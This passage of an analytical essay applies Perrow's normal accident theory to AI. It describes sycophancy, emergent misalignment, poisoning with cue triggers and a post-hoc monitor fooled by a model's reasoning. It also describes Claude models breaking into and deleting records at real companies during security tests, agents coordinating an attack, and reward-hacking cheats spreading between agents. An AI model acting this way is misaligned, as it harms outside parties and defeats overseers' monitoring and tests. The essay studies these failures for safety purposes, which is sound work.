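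Downer also discusses transformation processes in a footnote. Perrow recognised that engineers do not fully understand the reactions in rockets and power plants, Downer writes, but these are "known unknowns", and Perrow's theory overlooks mistakes about things engineers think they understand. Trained models involve both problems. Developers know that they cannot explain most of what happens inside a model. They may also believe that it has learned to be honest because it gave honest answers in tests, and that belief, like Boeing's, could be reasonable but wrong. Downer's concept better describes an accident caused by such a belief, while Perrow's account of transformation helps explain why developers would hold it.

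### Chemicals do not have goals

Unlike a chemical, a capable model may pursue a goal and may behave differently because somebody is testing it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that applies Leveson's book of the same name to AI, treats this as the feature that sets AI apart. AI systems could "act back" on the people and institutions that oversee them, for example by falsifying activity records, copying themselves beyond the developer's reach or influencing politicians. Safety then becomes partly a security problem, with an opponent that looks for weak points. The essay is about losing control of AI and does not criticise Perrow, but the point applies to the analogy because the materials in a chemical plant do not look for weak points in the equipment that contains them.

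The difference affects how much protection a backup gives. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But a model that has learned what both programs miss can choose such an action every time. Backups can also fail together without an opponent. Leveson and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on a second rubber seal that failed along with the first.

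Defenders of the analogy can point out that one of Perrow's transformation industries deals with living things, and that bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without having goals. But bacteria do not work out what a particular test detects, so this answers only part of the objection. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI", arguing that risk arises when the parts of a real system, including people and organisations, interact. That need not conflict with the essay, since a model evading its monitor is also an interaction between parts.

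A better reply is that opacity makes harmful goals hard to detect. If engineers could find a model's goals in its weights, they would not have to rely on tests that the model might recognise. Transformation therefore helps explain why people could miss the danger, but it is little help in judging how hard a capable model might work to hide it. Anyone who reasoned only from reactors would underestimate that effort.

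### A vague theory

In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins complained of "ill-defined concepts" and "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling" (quoted in Sammarco, *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, 2005). Disagreements about AI support his complaint. Maas considers many AI systems more prone to system accidents than nuclear power, while Bianchi and colleagues put the AI of 2023 on the loosely coupled side of the chart.

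In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow concedes that the ratings of industries may have come partly "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". If so, the chart was partly based on the same accident records it is meant to predict.

Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with the accident record. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks lower but kills many people. They also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants and refineries against Perrow, who rated manufacturing as low-risk. This last example is mistaken, because Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous corner. The mining deaths don't refute the theory either, because it predicts system accidents, not accidents in general.

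The airliners are harder for Perrow to explain. He can answer that system accidents are rare anyway, but this makes his theory difficult to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that an accident-free record never rules out a future normal accident.

Leveson and colleagues also explain the safety of bakeries more simply than Perrow, who attributed it to their linear interactions. They argue that transformation is dangerous only when it produces high energy or toxins that the plant does not control properly, so even a complex bakery would pose little danger. For AI, the equivalent of energy would be what a model can affect, such as bank accounts, machinery or the decisions of people who trust it. A model that suggests names for paint colours can do little harm, even if nobody understands it.

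Leveson and colleagues therefore reject Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. Engineers can't change how a nuclear reaction behaves, but they can change the design of the plant around it. They can use less hazardous materials, remove unnecessary complexity, separate the parts, or add interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. This is good advice for AI too, especially about limiting what a model can reach. But Leveson and colleagues accept that simpler and looser designs are often less efficient.

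A more optimistic school of researchers has studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Leveson and colleagues reply that these organisations had unusual advantages. Their technology was stable, and their staff, in the words of two researchers from the optimistic school, "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". AI companies have neither stable technology nor staff who understand it that well.

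Kroll and colleagues apply this tradition to current AI, arguing that people usually knew about the risks before famous disasters and failed to act because of rushed work, bad incentives or a reluctance to report bad news. Perrow said much the same about Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Three Mile Island is more awkward for him, because the accident that prompted his theory also came with a warning. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. But developers can only act on warnings they recognise, and opacity makes warnings harder to recognise.

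### Testing the theory on refineries

Frederick Wolf, with Eli Berniker and others, tried to replace Perrow's judgements with measurements. In Sammarco's description, Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, the largest number of states the plant could be in. This number grows quickly, and ten control points with three settings each would already allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Berniker's *Complex Systems Failure* (2012) justifies this approach on the grounds that complex systems are likely to fail because they can fail in so many ways.

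In a sample of 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997, Wolf found that more complex and tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions. Wolf also linked accidental releases to the resources a refinery had available. A link that strong would appear in about 1 in 100 samples if there were no real connection. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a companion study, found the same link after controlling for complexity and coupling, but found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment.

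The refinery study is better evidence than Perrow's chart, and it answers part of Hopkins's complaint. But it covers only one industry, and its index works only for refineries. Larger plants also have more pipes that can leak, so size might explain some of the result. The main limit for the comparison with AI is that every refinery transforms its material, so the study can show that complexity matters among transformation processes, but not that transformation makes a system more complex than assembly does.

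Sammarco tried something similar with computers, having 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex versions harder to predict, observe and use. Five of the 15 measures of complexity Sammarco tried, which included counts of the separate paths through the system, tracked these opinions, but the study did not measure accidents.

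Counting paths would not work well for a neural network. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, paths between one input and one output. This number is the same before and after training, so it cannot measure what the model has learned or how well anyone understands it.

### Recombinant DNA since 1984

Recombinant DNA offers another test, because Perrow judged it before it had much of a record. Engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin, and farmers have grown engineered crops on a large scale since the 1990s. Nobody has shown that an engineered organism caused an epidemic or an ecological disaster, although the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute.

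Surprises of the kind Perrow described have occurred. In 1989, contaminated batches of the food supplement L-tryptophan from a Japanese manufacturer made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. The company had recently switched to a more productive engineered bacterium and begun using less carbon to purify the product. Investigators never settled whether one of these changes was responsible or both were. In 2001, Australian scientists reported adding a mouse gene to the mousepox virus in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus, which did not escape from the laboratory, unexpectedly killed naturally resistant mice and about half of the vaccinated ones.

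The 42 years without a recombinant DNA catastrophe are therefore evidence against a high risk, but not against a low one. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% every year, the probability of 42 years without one would be about 12%, which makes a risk that high doubtful. If the chance were 1%, the probability would be about 66%, so the record would be unsurprising. The record is also compatible with Perrow's claim, which was only that recombinant DNA was "arguably" capable of catastrophe.

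The history of recombinant DNA research gives limited support to Perrow's 1984 call for tighter restrictions. In 1974, leading biologists voluntarily paused some experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules. The riskiest permitted work required sealed laboratories, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. The agency began relaxing these rules within a few years, so policy was already moving away from Perrow's recommendation when he made it. No known catastrophe followed. The earlier caution may still have helped by giving scientists time to learn which experiments were safe, though nobody can say what would have happened without it. AI developers would find these safeguards harder to copy, because downloaded model weights work as well on a stranger's computer as in the laboratory.

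## What training failures and AI incidents show

Part of the dispute is about facts. The comparison with reactors and chemical plants is stronger if training changes that are harmless on their own can have large effects together, if engineers are unlikely to understand their models soon, and if failures in deployed models spread faster than people can stop them. Experiments and companies' accounts of their own failures now offer evidence on each point.

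### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. The feedback change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree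 with them.

OpenAI tested the combined model rather than only testing each change separately. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

Users soon noticed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI had also seen the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

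OpenAI's update scores fairly high on Perrow's criteria for complexity. The reward signals are controls that interact, since adding one changes how much the others count. Test scores and clicks gave the company only indirect information about how the model treated people. Even afterwards, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part".

The effects of the changes may simply have added up, however. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves honesty ahead by 6 points, but all three together put flattery ahead by 2. An engineer who knew these numbers could predict the result by adding them up. To find out whether the real changes worked this way, OpenAI would have had to train versions without each of them, and it does not mention such an experiment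 in its account.

The update was loosely coupled. OpenAI had kept the old model and could soften the new one's behaviour by changing its instructions, and one user's conversation would not disturb another's. Only the distribution was fast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the release took two days. The rollback also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. Nothing broke, so the update was not a system accident in Perrow's original sense. It is closer to the accident without failures that he later accepted, although overruling the testers was an ordinary mistake.

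### Narrow training with broad effects

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these requests did not show the effect, although the code was just as insecure.

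Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI. They also produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it examples of them, had a similar effect.

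This is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but the training was not harmless. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment did not appear until about a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The effect was also easy to reverse, since fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the parts of a training set can interact. They found that a model trained only on "poisoned" examples, chosen to give it an unwanted trait, learned little or nothing of the trait. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task, the model did learn the trait, and showed it mainly when a prompt contained a particular cue.

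Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples lead the model to connect the trait with the cue, although most people would expect clean data to dilute the bad. In the poisoned examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so it is unclear which of them the trait belongs with. The clean examples resolve this by showing the task without the cue or the trait.

Adding up separate effects, as the sum about flattery does, cannot produce this result. The result is very close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, and a company that checked each batch of data separately could approve both. But the experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, with data the researchers constructed for the purpose, so they do not show how often such interactions occur when a company trains a large model.

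### What interpretability can explain

Researchers later explained much of what was surprising about emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's activations into features, to identify 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. They then artificially strengthened each one to see what it did.

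One feature, the "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. It responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text in its early training, including villains. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens the villains because they are the characters most likely to give such answers, and the model then shows their other habits too. This would also help explain why a small number of good examples can reverse the effect.

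The toxic persona could serve as a warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and ordinary tests still found no misalignment.

Later work has extended the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the underlying pattern before anyone has trained a misaligned model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations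 before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

So a result that surprised its discoverers in 2025 was partly predictable by the middle of 2026, which counts against treating opacity as permanent. But Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short round of training, all advantages that an engineer looking for an unknown fault lacks.

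Sceptics doubt that a full explanation is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a useful explanation must be short enough for a person to grasp. This is a strong objection to explaining everything a model does, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. Chemists control reactions without following every molecule, and Wang and colleagues could suppress misalignment without understanding most of GPT-4o.

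Engineers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this kind of oversight is weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, the institute estimates that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with problems that take about 6 minutes for earlier models.

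### Security tests that reached real companies

Bianchi and colleagues called AI loosely coupled in 2023, and more recent incidents can help show whether it still is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models, working for hours without supervision, broke into other organisations' computers.

All four happened during security exercises that an outside firm had built. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

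In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to access a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

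Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three incidents known by then. The company at first thought they were mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system.

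Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company could not find a single cause for this behavior in training, and interpretability tools gave only weak hints about what the model internally represented as true.

It did find one training decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, so it left them out of the other version, which it also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. That version did slightly worse in safety tests, but by no more than training runs usually vary. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

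The company now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Those models differ from Mythos 5 in other ways, so the missing tasks cannot explain the whole gap. But the decision resembles the one about GPT-4o, in which reassuring test results and a pleasant model also outweighed weak signs of trouble.

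The incidents are poor evidence of tight coupling. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in, but nobody noticed. Anthropic did not find one from January until August. When AISI misconfigured its own test, the model ran code on an outside service while trying to reach the institute's systems. This set off a security alert, and no damage followed. The fastest part of the Mythos 5 incident was the spread of the package through PyPI, which removed it in less than an hour.

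The configuration error, the immediate cause in Anthropic's case, looks like a component failure, because anyone could have predicted that a model told to break into computers might attack real ones if connected to them. But the error needed a second failure to do harm, since a more cautious model would have stopped. Anthropic's internal research model did stop its attack after identifying the target as real, though it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

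A later check of Anthropic's monitoring programs gives more reason to see this as a system accident. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's misjudgement could therefore also disable a program meant to catch it, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow warned about. Other monitors would have caught the attack, but they were not running in these tests.

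### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single model working alone. In another case in 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a days-long attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that incident. Connections between agents could make AI more tightly coupled than it was in 2023.

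In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how bad behaviour spreads between connected agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

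| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

All these figures come from one OpenAI model. Other models also copied accepted cheats, but the only Anthropic model in the experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time.

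Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not simply persist.

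This is closer to tight coupling than anything Bianchi and colleagues described, but the coupling depends on how people set up the network. Agents that cannot see each other's work cannot copy it, and the gap between rounds leaves time for a warning, although its timing matters. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record did not say whether it had passed.

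Perrow's categories do not fit the result well. The faulty test is a failed component, and the cheat spreads through a record that anyone can read, so its path is mostly visible. But the agents are copying something that appears to be allowed, rather than breaking one after another as overloaded pumps would.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" is a better name for this. Vaughan used it to explain how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals before the Challenger disaster. Each flight that returned safely made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies, which they say treat passed tests and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Vaid's agents changed much faster than NASA did. In one experiment with the model in the table, a single accepted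 cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. All the agents, including those with no cheat to copy, had read that code passing the tests would be accepted.
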